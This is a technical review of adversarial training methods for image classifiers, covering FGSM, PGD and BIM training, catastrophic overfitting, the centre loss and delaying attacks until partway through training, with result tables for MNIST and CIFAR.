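| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training gave networks of either size no resistance to PGD. Both networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a pattern Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking. Adding a small random step before FGSM had exposed the masked gradients of the ImageNet network, but here it lowered the wide network's accuracy under attack only from 95.1% to 95.0%, so it did not reveal the weakness that PGD did.

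On MNIST, FGSM training also lowered clean accuracy more than PGD training did, from 99.2% to 92.9%, compared with 98.8% for a PGD-trained network of the same size. The FGSM-trained network had zero accuracy against PGD. Mądry and colleagues expect FGSM to be a reasonable training attack at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

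Width mainly helped clean accuracy. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple CIFAR-10 network and by 7.9 points in the wide one. Accuracy against 20-step PGD was only 2.1 points higher in the wide network.

The training losses help explain this. The simple network was too small to fit the attacked training pictures. Its average loss on them was 1.11, about half the 2.30 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. The wide network fitted them almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.0218, but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test pictures. Its remaining weakness against PGD was mostly a failure to generalise from the training pictures to new ones.

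On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had only 2 and 4 filters, then repeatedly doubled its size. Even small networks became accurate classifiers under ordinary training, but with PGD training they ended up giving every picture the same label.

A network that gives every input the same answer is useless but perfectly robust, since no attack can change its answer. If it gives each class a probability of about one in ten, its loss stays near 2.30 under any attack. An attack can push the loss of an accurate but fragile network far above that, so the constant network does better on the min-max objective. Introducing attacks later would let a small network learn to classify first. Mądry and colleagues did not test such a delay. If, as they believe, the network is too small to be both accurate and robust, a delay would only postpone the failure.

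These results partly support the 2016 guess that iterative training needs larger models. But the simple CIFAR-10 network reached 43.7% robust accuracy, so a very large network was not essential on that dataset.

MNIST is also an unusually easy case. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters worked as thresholds, setting every pixel value below a certain level to zero. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a threshold can remove much of a change of 0.3. Photographs have many intermediate values, so this method does not work on them. Thresholds alone were not enough even on MNIST. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test picture.

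### What 100,000 restarts show

Training with one PGD run per picture makes sense only if runs from different starting points reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues checked this on five pictures from each dataset, running PGD on each picture from 100,000 random points until the loss levelled off. For each picture and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

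The attacks ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the line between any two endpoints. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks within the budget, and a single run will usually reach one about as high as the others.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Even 100,000 starting points cover very little of a space with 784 dimensions for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Two inputs with similar losses can also differ in whether the network classifies them correctly. On MNIST, running 40-step PGD from 20 starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

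Two later checks suggest that PGD comes close to the true worst case but misses some adversarial examples. *Fast is better than free* tests small MNIST networks exactly, by proving for each picture whether any allowed change can alter the classification. At a budget of 0.1, a PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but its true robust accuracy was 96.7%. The exact test took too long at the full budget of 0.3 or on larger datasets.

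Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and measured 46.31% accuracy against 50-step PGD and 44.33% against AutoAttack. When they used a running average of the network's parameters from training, accuracy was 54.17% and 50.49%. PGD overestimated robustness by 2.0 points without averaging and 3.7 points with it.

### How many steps does training need?

*Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) compared networks trained on FGSM, 10-step BIM and 30-step BIM. Training again mixed clean and attacked images, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST. The step size was always the budget divided by the number of steps, so the 30-step attack took shorter steps than the 10-step attack and could move no further in total. The robust accuracies below were measured against 30-step BIM.

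| Training attack | MNIST clean | MNIST robust | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST robust | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.10% | 2.13% | 92.09% | 6.18% | 17 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 98.97% | 93.24% | 88.59% | 65.96% | 56 |
| BIM, 30 steps | 99.06% | 93.51% | 86.52% | 70.75% | 142 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that very small steps help only marginally, which is true for MNIST, where the extra 20 steps added 0.3 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the extra steps raised robust accuracy by 4.8 points, lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and made training two and a half times slower.

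In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps more finely and included CIFAR-10. The error rate that BIM caused levelled off at around five steps on all three datasets, for both ordinary and BIM-trained networks. They concluded that about five steps are enough for training. But they varied the attack only on finished networks, and did not train a separate network at each step count. In the Fashion-MNIST figures above, the network trained on more steps was more robust even though ten-step and 30-step attacks were almost equally damaging, so the step count at which the damage levels off may not be enough for training.

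The total distance the steps can cover matters as well as their number. After a random start, a pixel value can be up to 2ε from the opposite edge of its allowed range. Liu and colleagues kept the number of steps at 30 and varied their size. On Fashion-MNIST, training on attacks that started at random but could move each pixel by only ε produced a much less robust network than training on attacks that could move pixels further.

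They also spread each attack over several epochs. Each epoch adds one step to the adversarial examples from the epoch before, and after a fixed number of epochs the attack starts again from the clean images. On CIFAR-10, this gave a robust accuracy of 43.69% and a clean accuracy of 77.21%, about three and nearly four points lower than full BIM training. It cut training time by up to 76%.

### One step with a random start

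*Fast is better than free* showed that even FGSM training can give real robustness if the attack starts from a random point. The networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, and their robust accuracy was measured against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
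| Random point | 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD run took 69. In this comparison, the best one-step network was 4.6 points less robust than the PGD network, although the paper describes one-step training as equally effective.

The random start made little difference to seven-step training, but one-step training failed without it. *Fast is better than free* attributes this failure to training examples that don't cover the whole budget. FGSM from the clean image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, about three eighths of the values end up inside the budget rather than at its edge. With a step of 2ε, clipping leaves every value at the edge, wherever it started. The examples then vary as little as those of plain FGSM, and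 the network again has no robustness to PGD.

Both failures in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. If the developer monitors accuracy under PGD and stops training as soon as it drops, the network keeps some robustness. With this early stopping, the plain FGSM network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on plain FGSM and saved a copy every 100 batches. In each of three runs, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100. Between one saved copy and the next, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks, which had been closely aligned, became unrelated. From then on, FGSM no longer found harmful changes, so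 the network was effectively training on clean images.

A weak iterative test can also miss the collapse. Accuracy against three PGD steps of size 2 rose to 86% while the network was failing against ten-step PGD. Not counting any random start, the three steps can change a pixel value by at most 6, when the permitted change is 8.

### Preventing the collapse

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network with FGSM at many different budgets. The network, trained at ε = 8, was still accurate at ε = 6, but its accuracy dropped sharply at ε = 2. It had learned to resist changes of about the size used in training but not smaller ones, which they call epsilon overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern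 instead of the picture's content. The random-label experiment by He and colleagues also supports this comparison.

The SORA method gives early warning of the collapse with almost no extra computation, because it compares two gradients that one-step training already computes, one at the random starting point and one at the attacked image. The two point in nearly the same direction if the loss is close to linear. In one FGSM run, their alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

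SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign and g′ the gradient at the attacked picture. Along the attack direction, the loss rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g, at the start and at a rate of p·g′ at the end. The ratio v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁ is the share of the slope that remains. If the slope falls steadily over a step of size α, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a distance of α / (1 − v). SORA therefore sets the maximum step to

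α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

with pixel values from 0 to 1 and v averaged over recent batches. If half the slope remains, α* is 0.04, or about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. If more than about 68% remains, α* is at its cap, which is 16 for ε = 8. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*.

On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run. Adjusting it mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which other fast methods often collapse. There SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which widens the random start and removes the clipping, reached 74.86% and 1.90%. The gap in robust accuracy was smaller on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA scored 18.56% and N-FGSM scored 15.52%.

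Teymourian and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attacks, but their test of SORA's components only partly supports this. On PathMNIST, removing the choice of step size lowered accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%.

Pan repairs the network after the collapse has begun. During training, he keeps a running average of the parameters, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. If accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best, he resets the network to this average. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it, though four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Resetting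 to the average cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because its average eventually loses robustness too.

The four runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half as long as PGD training with averaged parameters, for which Pan and Yao measured 50.49%. NuAT was the most robust of the established fast methods in Pan and Yao's comparison, with 80.98% clean accuracy and 50.10% robust accuracy. PGD training with averaging was slightly better on both measures, with 82.36% clean accuracy, but took 2.4 times as long as NuAT.

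## VGG, ResNet and DenseNet in 2018: attacks introduced partway through training

Mądry and colleagues trained on attacks from the first update. In *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) started with clean images and added BIM examples a third or half of the way through training. They did not train any network without the delay, because the paper is mainly about adding a term called the centre loss to the loss function.

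### The centre loss

A classifier reduces each picture to a list of numbers, called features, F(x), and the last layer turns these into a score for each class. The usual training loss, softmax cross-entropy, is low when the correct class scores well above the others. Minimizing it separates the classes but can still leave the features of pictures within one class widely scattered.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, wanted tighter groups, because a face recognition system has to tell apart people who were not in its training set. They gave each class a centre, c, and added a penalty for distance from it:

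Loss = Σ [ −log p(y | x) ] + (λ/2) · Σ ‖F(x) − c_y‖²

The first sum is the usual loss, where p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The second is a penalty that adds up the squared distances between each picture's features and the centre of its class, and λ sets its weight. The penalty would be useless alone, since the network could reduce it to zero by shrinking all the features and centres to zero.

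Ideally, each centre would be the average of the features of every training picture in the class, but recomputing this after each update would take too long. Wen and colleagues instead move the centre part of the way towards the n pictures of that class in the current batch:

c ← c + α · Σ (F(x) − c) / (1 + n)

Suppose there is only one feature, the centre is at 2, and the batch contains two pictures of the class, with features 4 and 6. Their differences from the centre add up to 6, and dividing by 3 gives 2. With α = 0.5, the centre moves by half of that, to 3. The penalty pulls the two pictures' features down towards the centre.

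Agarwal and colleagues expected tight, well-separated groups of features to make attacks harder, because an attack would have to move the features further to reach another class. But the budget limits the change to the pixels, not to the features, so tighter groups help only if a small change to the pixels can't move the features that far. In an illustration on MNIST with two features per picture, the features spread over several hundred units under the usual loss and only about ten under the centre loss. Both the classes and the gaps between them shrank, so the plot doesn't show how much an attacker would need to change the pixels.

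### The training schedule

The MNIST network had three hidden layers of 200 units each. Agarwal and colleagues used three standard designs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet-18 has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, and each layer of DenseNet-40 also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

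Training on MNIST ran for 30 epochs, with BIM examples added after epoch 10. On both CIFAR datasets, it ran for 300 epochs, with BIM examples added after epoch 150. In both cases, training switched abruptly from clean images to a mixture of clean and attacked ones, in unstated proportions. The attacks were computed during training, using the network's current weights.

Agarwal and colleagues say the delay is important because it lets the network first reach "a decent performance with clean examples." Their networks had reached 90% of the expected accuracy when they introduced the attacks. For an MNIST network expected to reach 98%, that means about 88%, which such networks usually pass within an epoch or two. The 90% figure therefore doesn't explain why they waited ten epochs, and they give no separate reason for waiting until halfway through training on CIFAR.

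They chose BIM because it is stronger than FGSM and faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. They cite a survey by Akhtar and Mian (2018), *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, which rates BIM one grade above FGSM but describes its grades as an impression from the literature. The speed difference is easier to establish. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 iterations at each of nine settings, or 9,000 per picture, whereas BIM usually takes about ten.

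### Accuracy before and after

The table shows the networks trained with the usual loss. "Before" means training on clean pictures only, and "after" means training with the delayed BIM examples. The last column gives accuracy on new BIM examples made against the finished network.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Change (points) | BIM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three hidden layers | 97.91% | 98.01% | +0.10 | 94.33% |
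| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 93.42% | 87.26% | −6.16 | 61.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.97% | 89.30% | −5.67 | 60.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 94.37% | 88.19% | −6.18 | 66.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 73.33% | 70.10% | −3.23 | 44.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.13% | 70.18% | −4.95 | 47.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 75.85% | 69.19% | −6.66 | 44.48% |

The MNIST network lost no clean accuracy. The three CIFAR-10 networks each lost about six points, despite their different designs. On CIFAR-100, the loss ranged from about three points to nearly seven.

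Agarwal and colleagues tested the clean-trained networks with PGD but not with BIM. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 8.47% for VGG-19 and below 1% for ResNet and DenseNet. Training on BIM therefore almost certainly made the networks much more robust, unless the attack used to test them afterward was far weaker.

The before and after figures are not quite comparable. Each "before" figure is the average of five networks. Because adversarial training was slow, Agarwal and colleagues applied it only to the best model of each design, and the "after" figures have no averages or ranges. They do not say how they chose the best model, or whether they continued training it or retrained the same design from scratch. The remark about reaching 90% of the expected accuracy suggests that they retrained from scratch.

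If they chose the saved network by clean accuracy and continued training from it, its accuracy before the attacks were introduced would be a little above the average, so the table would slightly understate the loss. The error is probably small for most of these networks, because clean accuracy varied by about 0.2 or 0.3 points between the five runs of each CIFAR design, except ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where it varied by 0.8. The differences between designs on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much, but a loss of six points is much larger than the variation between runs.

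### What the delay may have contributed

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, trained on PGD from the first update, lost 7.9 and 13.3 points of clean accuracy. The delay may not explain the smaller losses here, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Mądry and colleagues attacked every picture, whereas Agarwal and colleagues kept some clean pictures in training, which usually helps clean accuracy. The networks also differed, and the attacks may not have been equally strong.

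The learning rate is a further complication. Agarwal and colleagues started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten at 50% and again at 75% of the run. If they kept this schedule for adversarial training, the rate on CIFAR would have fallen to 0.01 at epoch 150, just as the attacks began, and to 0.001 at epoch 225. The second half of the run would then have contained half the updates but only 5% of the learning rate summed over all epochs, so most of the change in the networks' weights would have come from training on clean images, before the attacks began.

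The learning rate dropped tenfold exactly at the switch to adversarial training. This might have protected clean accuracy, since small updates are less likely to undo what the network has already learned, but it could equally have limited how robust the networks became. The 2016 delay test on ImageNet had a similar problem because its learning rate also fell, although it did so throughout training.

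Measuring the effect of the delay would require training the same network with BIM from the first epoch, with the same attack, batches and learning-rate schedule. It would also help to move the switch point to epoch 100 or 200 while keeping the learning-rate drop at 150. Without such runs, the CIFAR results show that a network can become more robust when attacks begin halfway through training, but not that waiting is better than starting at once. Experiments on CIFAR in 2020 compared different switch points directly.

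On MNIST, by contrast, the attacks began after epoch 10 but the learning rate did not fall until epoch 15, so the network trained on attacks at the full rate for five epochs. It still lost no clean accuracy, so a low learning rate was not necessary to protect clean accuracy on this easy dataset. There is also no sign that the delay was necessary, since Mądry and colleagues' larger MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy with attacks from the start.

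### How strong was the attack?

Agarwal and colleagues do not state the budget, step size or number of steps for BIM for any dataset. The only budget they report is ε = 0.3, for a preliminary FGSM test on MNIST. Robust accuracy means little without a budget, since any classifier can look robust if the permitted changes are small enough.

Their CIFAR-10 figures are high compared with results from experiments that do state the perturbation budget. For example, *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports that a ResNet-20 trained on seven-step PGD reached 76.67% clean accuracy and 43.01% accuracy under 20-step BIM at ε = 8.

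Pang and colleagues trained two ResNet-32 networks on ten-step PGD and tested them against ten-step PGD at the same budget. One had 80.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% under attack, and the other had 83.7% and 49.7%. The DenseNet-40 trained on delayed BIM appears to beat both networks on both measures, with 88.19% clean accuracy and 66.34% under attack. A well-chosen delay might conceivably produce this result, but a smaller budget or a weaker attack is a simpler explanation.

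The FGSM results for the clean-trained networks also suggest a small budget. Under FGSM, these networks were 55% to 72% accurate on CIFAR-10, about twice the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' clean-trained networks at ε = 8. Masked gradients could also make FGSM fail, but they would probably have hampered PGD too, and PGD cut the clean-trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.81%.

One possible cause is the scale of the pixel values. Agarwal and colleagues normalised the MNIST images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale. If they applied a budget of 0.3 after this step, each pixel could change by only about 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. This would help explain why their small MNIST network, trained only on clean images, still classified 70% of FGSM examples correctly at a nominal budget of 0.3, while Goodfellow and colleagues'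 ordinary network classified only 10.6% correctly at a budget of 0.25. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which scale the budget applied to, so this is a guess.

Agarwal and colleagues also used only BIM to attack the adversarially trained networks, and a test with a single attack is weak evidence of robustness to others. They had already tested the clean-trained networks with FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a black-box attack that changes one pixel, and accuracy varied greatly between attacks. A DenseNet-40 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with the centre loss was 23.91% accurate under PGD but only 0.18% under Carlini-Wagner. ResNet-18 was more accurate under Carlini-Wagner (59.57%) than under PGD (29.26%).

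### Does the centre loss help?

Agarwal and colleagues also trained every network with the centre loss, using the same delays. They conclude that it improves robustness even when combined with adversarial training. The table compares the two losses after BIM training.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, usual loss | Clean, centre loss | BIM, usual loss | BIM, centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Three hidden layers | 98.01% | 98.69% | 94.33% | 94.22% |
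| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 87.26% | 85.89% | 61.39% | 65.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 89.30% | 88.43% | 60.45% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 88.19% | 86.02% | 66.34% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 70.10% | 69.89% | 44.00% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 70.18% | 71.25% | 47.68% | 49.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 69.19% | 68.30% | 44.48% | 35.86% |

On CIFAR-10, the centre loss raised accuracy under BIM by four to six points and lowered clean accuracy by one or two. On CIFAR-100, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 improved, but DenseNet-40 lost 8.6 points under BIM, a larger change than any of the gains. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss this result, although it contradicts their conclusion.

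Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each cell represents only one network. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 varied by 3.5 points across the five runs of the clean-trained DenseNet-40 with the centre loss, so ResNet-18's gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret. The gains on CIFAR-10 are more convincing because all three designs improved by similar amounts.

The effect was much larger without adversarial training, where the centre loss raised the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy under PGD by 19 to 28 points. It helped little against the one-pixel attack, which works by trial and error without using gradients. The best gain was two points, for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, while DenseNet-40 on the same dataset lost nearly six. Partial gradient masking by the centre loss would explain this pattern, but so might the difference between changing one pixel a lot and changing every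 pixel a little.

Pang and colleagues found that the centre loss barely helped clean-trained CIFAR-10 networks, raising accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 8 only from 3.7% to 4.4%. They argue that with the centre loss, the network cannot be trained solely to tighten the groups, because the centres move during training and the network must also keep the classes apart.

The weight of the penalty, λ, may explain part of the disagreement. Agarwal and colleagues set it to 1, whereas Wen and colleagues used 0.003 in their main face recognition experiments and tried nothing above 0.1 when they varied it for that task. Pang and colleagues say they followed the original settings, so their penalty may have been hundreds of times weaker than Agarwal and colleagues'. The unknown budget in the 2018 experiment could also explain much of the disagreement.

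Pang and colleagues propose fixing the centres as far apart as possible before training, then training the network only to bring each picture's features close to the right centre. Without adversarial training, this gave 36.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 24.8% under fifty steps, even with the attack adapted to the new loss. Added to adversarial training, the method raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 49.7% to 54.8% when the training attacks aimed for a particular wrong class, but only from 55.4% to 56.3% when they aimed for any wrong class, as with BIM.

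## CIFAR in 2020: choosing the epoch at which attacks begin

The 2018 study had no undelayed networks to compare with its delayed ones. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained the same networks with and without a delay and tried several switch points. They mainly wanted to save compute, and on CIFAR the delay cut training time by 36% to 47%. The delayed networks were also at least as robust at the end of training, though later experiments suggest that this was mainly because they had overfitted less.

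### Do early attacks teach the network anything?

An adversarial example made in the first epoch targets a network whose parameters are still almost random. Gupta and colleagues suspected that such examples are of little use to the finished network. To check, they trained WideResNet-28x10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with ε = 8 and a step size of 2. They then made adversarial examples from the test images using the network's parameters from earlier epochs, and tested the finished network on them.

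The finished network classified the adversarial examples from early epochs almost as accurately as clean pictures. It misclassified far more of the examples from after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the early examples have "minimal influence on the learned model" and may even reduce its accuracy.

The test does not establish this, because it measures how well an attack on one set of parameters transfers to another, and robust networks resist most transferred attacks. In a separate black-box test, Gupta and colleagues generated adversarial examples by attacking an ordinary, fully trained copy of the network. A robust network classified 86.7% of them correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 87.9%. Examples can therefore be weak against a robust network even when they don't come from early in training.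 The finished network may also find early examples easy because it learned to resist them during training. Training without the early examples would show whether they matter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues had already tried something similar in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using the weaker FGSM attack instead of PGD for the first 20, and it ended up more robust than a network trained with PGD throughout. The early examples therefore influenced the final network, even though 100 epochs of PGD training followed. But the result also supports the practical case for delaying strong attacks, since they were unnecessary at the start and perhaps harmful.

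Their explanation uses a measure of how much an attack has left to gain:

c = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked picture x′. If the loss were linear from x′ on, c would be the most it could still rise within the budget. In the two-pixel picture, c is 72 at the point FGSM reaches, (4, −4), and 0 at the maximum, (4, 4). It is also 0 at (1, −4), where PGD can get stuck, so c = 0 does not guarantee that the attack has found the worst case.

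PGD brought c close to zero more easily in the early epochs than later. Wang, Ma and colleagues thought this meant the network was overfitting to strong attacks at the start. They proposed stopping each attack once c falls below a threshold, and lowering the threshold steadily to zero during training. Their method still used adversarial examples in the early epochs. Gupta and colleagues later tested whether clean images would work as well there.

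### Choosing the switch point

Their algorithm switches abruptly to adversarial training at an epoch S that the developer chooses. From then on, it attacks every image in every batch with ten-step PGD.

Gupta and colleagues trained the WideResNet for 155 epochs, starting the attacks at epoch 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 or 120. Robust accuracy was close to zero before the attacks began and rose quickly afterward. The networks that switched by epoch 85 did better than the one attacked from the start. Those that switched at 102 and 120 were less accurate on both clean and attacked images.

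The learning rate explains the difference. It started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150. The sum of the rate over the remaining epochs roughly measures how far the parameters can still move. This sum is 10.1 for the whole run, 1.6 after a switch at epoch 85, 0.08 after a switch at 102 and 0.03 after a switch at 120. A network trained on clean images has almost no robustness, so its parameters have to change a good deal after the switch, and by epoch 102 the learning rate is too low for that.

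For this reason, Gupta and colleagues advise against training a clean network to completion before switching to adversarial training. They recommend switching once clean accuracy has levelled off but before the first drop in the learning rate. Later researchers have, however, fine-tuned finished clean models by raising the attack strength gradually. *Ignition Phase* (2025) examines how much of training can be clean when the learning rate follows a smooth schedule, which has no sudden drop to avoid.

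They also give a rule for choosing S automatically. After each clean epoch i, the developer compares the training loss Lᵢ with its average over the previous W epochs, and switches if the two differ by no more than D%:

A = (Lᵢ₋W + … + Lᵢ₋₁) / W

switch if |Lᵢ − A| ≤ (D/100) · A

Suppose W = 5 and D = 5. If the last five losses are 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24, their average is 0.266. A new loss of 0.23 is 13.5% below that, so clean training continues. If the last five losses are 0.205, 0.200, 0.200, 0.195 and 0.195, their average is 0.199. A new loss of 0.190 is 4.5% below that, so the attacks begin.

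When the loss is falling by a steady r% per epoch, it is about r(W + 1)/2 percent below its recent average. With these settings, the switch therefore happens once the loss is falling by less than about 1.7% per epoch. A longer window or a smaller D delays the switch. Gupta and colleagues tuned W and D by experiment, so the rule replaces one setting with two and still needs some trial runs. It also does not account for the learning rate, so the developer has to make sure that the loss flattens before the first drop in the learning rate.

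### Training time and accuracy

Each table cell lists the figure for undelayed training first, then the one for delayed training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the attack used in training, which for MNIST was 40-step PGD with ε = 0.3.

| Dataset | Network | Hours | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28x10 | 14.7 → 7.8 | 48.5% → 49.7% | 86.8% → 87.9% |
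| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 6.8 → 3.7 | 41.0% → 41.1% | 75.2% → 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 37.0% → 40.4% | 73.8% → 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 15.2% → 15.2% | 44.2% → 46.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2.6 → 1.4 | 14.2% → 14.2% | 44.7% → 46.7% |
| MNIST | Two convolutional layers | 2.2 → 1.9 | 91.4% → 91.9% | 98.2% → 98.2% |

The clearest result is the time saved. The WideResNet took 2.2 hours to train on clean images alone, and its training times imply that the switch to adversarial training came at about epoch 85.

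Delaying the attacks raised clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and by one on the WideResNet, but lowered it by 0.8 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and by 1.0 on the ResNet-18. Training on clean images for more than half of a run therefore does not guarantee higher clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 lost clean accuracy but had the largest gain in robust accuracy, at 3.4 points.

Most of the other differences are small, and the table gives one number per setting with no range. Gupta and colleagues did repeat the WideResNet runs with different random starting parameters and saw similar curves.

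The gains held up under longer attacks. Against a 20-step attack, the WideResNet scored 46.8% without the delay and 47.9% with it, and against a 100-step attack it scored 46.5% and 47.4%. The delayed ResNet-18 kept its lead of nearly four points at both lengths. On CIFAR-100, the delayed and undelayed networks stayed within 0.1 points of each other. These attacks are all versions of PGD, so they might not reveal gradient masking.

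Changing the budget gave less consistent results. At ε = 12, the delayed WideResNet lost its advantage, scoring 35.5% against 35.7% for the undelayed one. On MNIST, at ε = 0.36, a little above the training budget, the delayed network's advantage grew to 48.8 points, with 62.2% accuracy against 13.4%. The delay may not be the reason for the MNIST gap, because those runs also reset the optimiser and its learning rate at the switch.

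Gupta and colleagues also tried a shorter schedule, in which they roughly halved the number of epochs, the learning-rate drops and the switch point. On this schedule, delaying the attacks cut training time by 28%, from 9.5 hours to 6.8, and raised robust accuracy by almost two points.

In another set of runs, they stopped training early. They waited for the first drop in the learning rate, then stopped once the loss on clean test images was within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs.

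| Network (CIFAR-10, stopped early) | Hours | Robust, 10 steps | Robust, 100 steps | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28x10 | 10.9 → 4.1 | 49.2% → 53.6% | 47.4% → 51.2% | 87.1% → 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 → 1.8 | 42.3% → 41.6% | 41.4% → 40.5% | 73.2% → 72.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.9 → 0.9 | 40.6% → 41.1% | 39.6% → 39.9% | 71.0% → 69.9% |

The WideResNet trained with both delayed attacks and early stopping was the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study, and it took just over a quarter of the time of the full run without a delay. Its training time implies that it stopped near epoch 115, after about 30 epochs of attacks.

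With early stopping, however, the delay did less for the smaller networks. It made the ResNet-50 slightly less robust, and the ResNet-18's gain shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5. If early stopping gives most of the same benefit as a delay, both may address the same problem.

### How much of the gain is less overfitting?

That problem is robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on test pictures as training continues, even while it keeps improving on attacked training pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It appears under the same attack used in training, unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training.

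One of Rice and colleagues' runs is almost the same as Gupta and colleagues' undelayed WideResNet run, with the same ten-step attack and the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after that drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same period. The final figures are nearly identical to the 48.5% and 86.8% that Gupta and colleagues reported.

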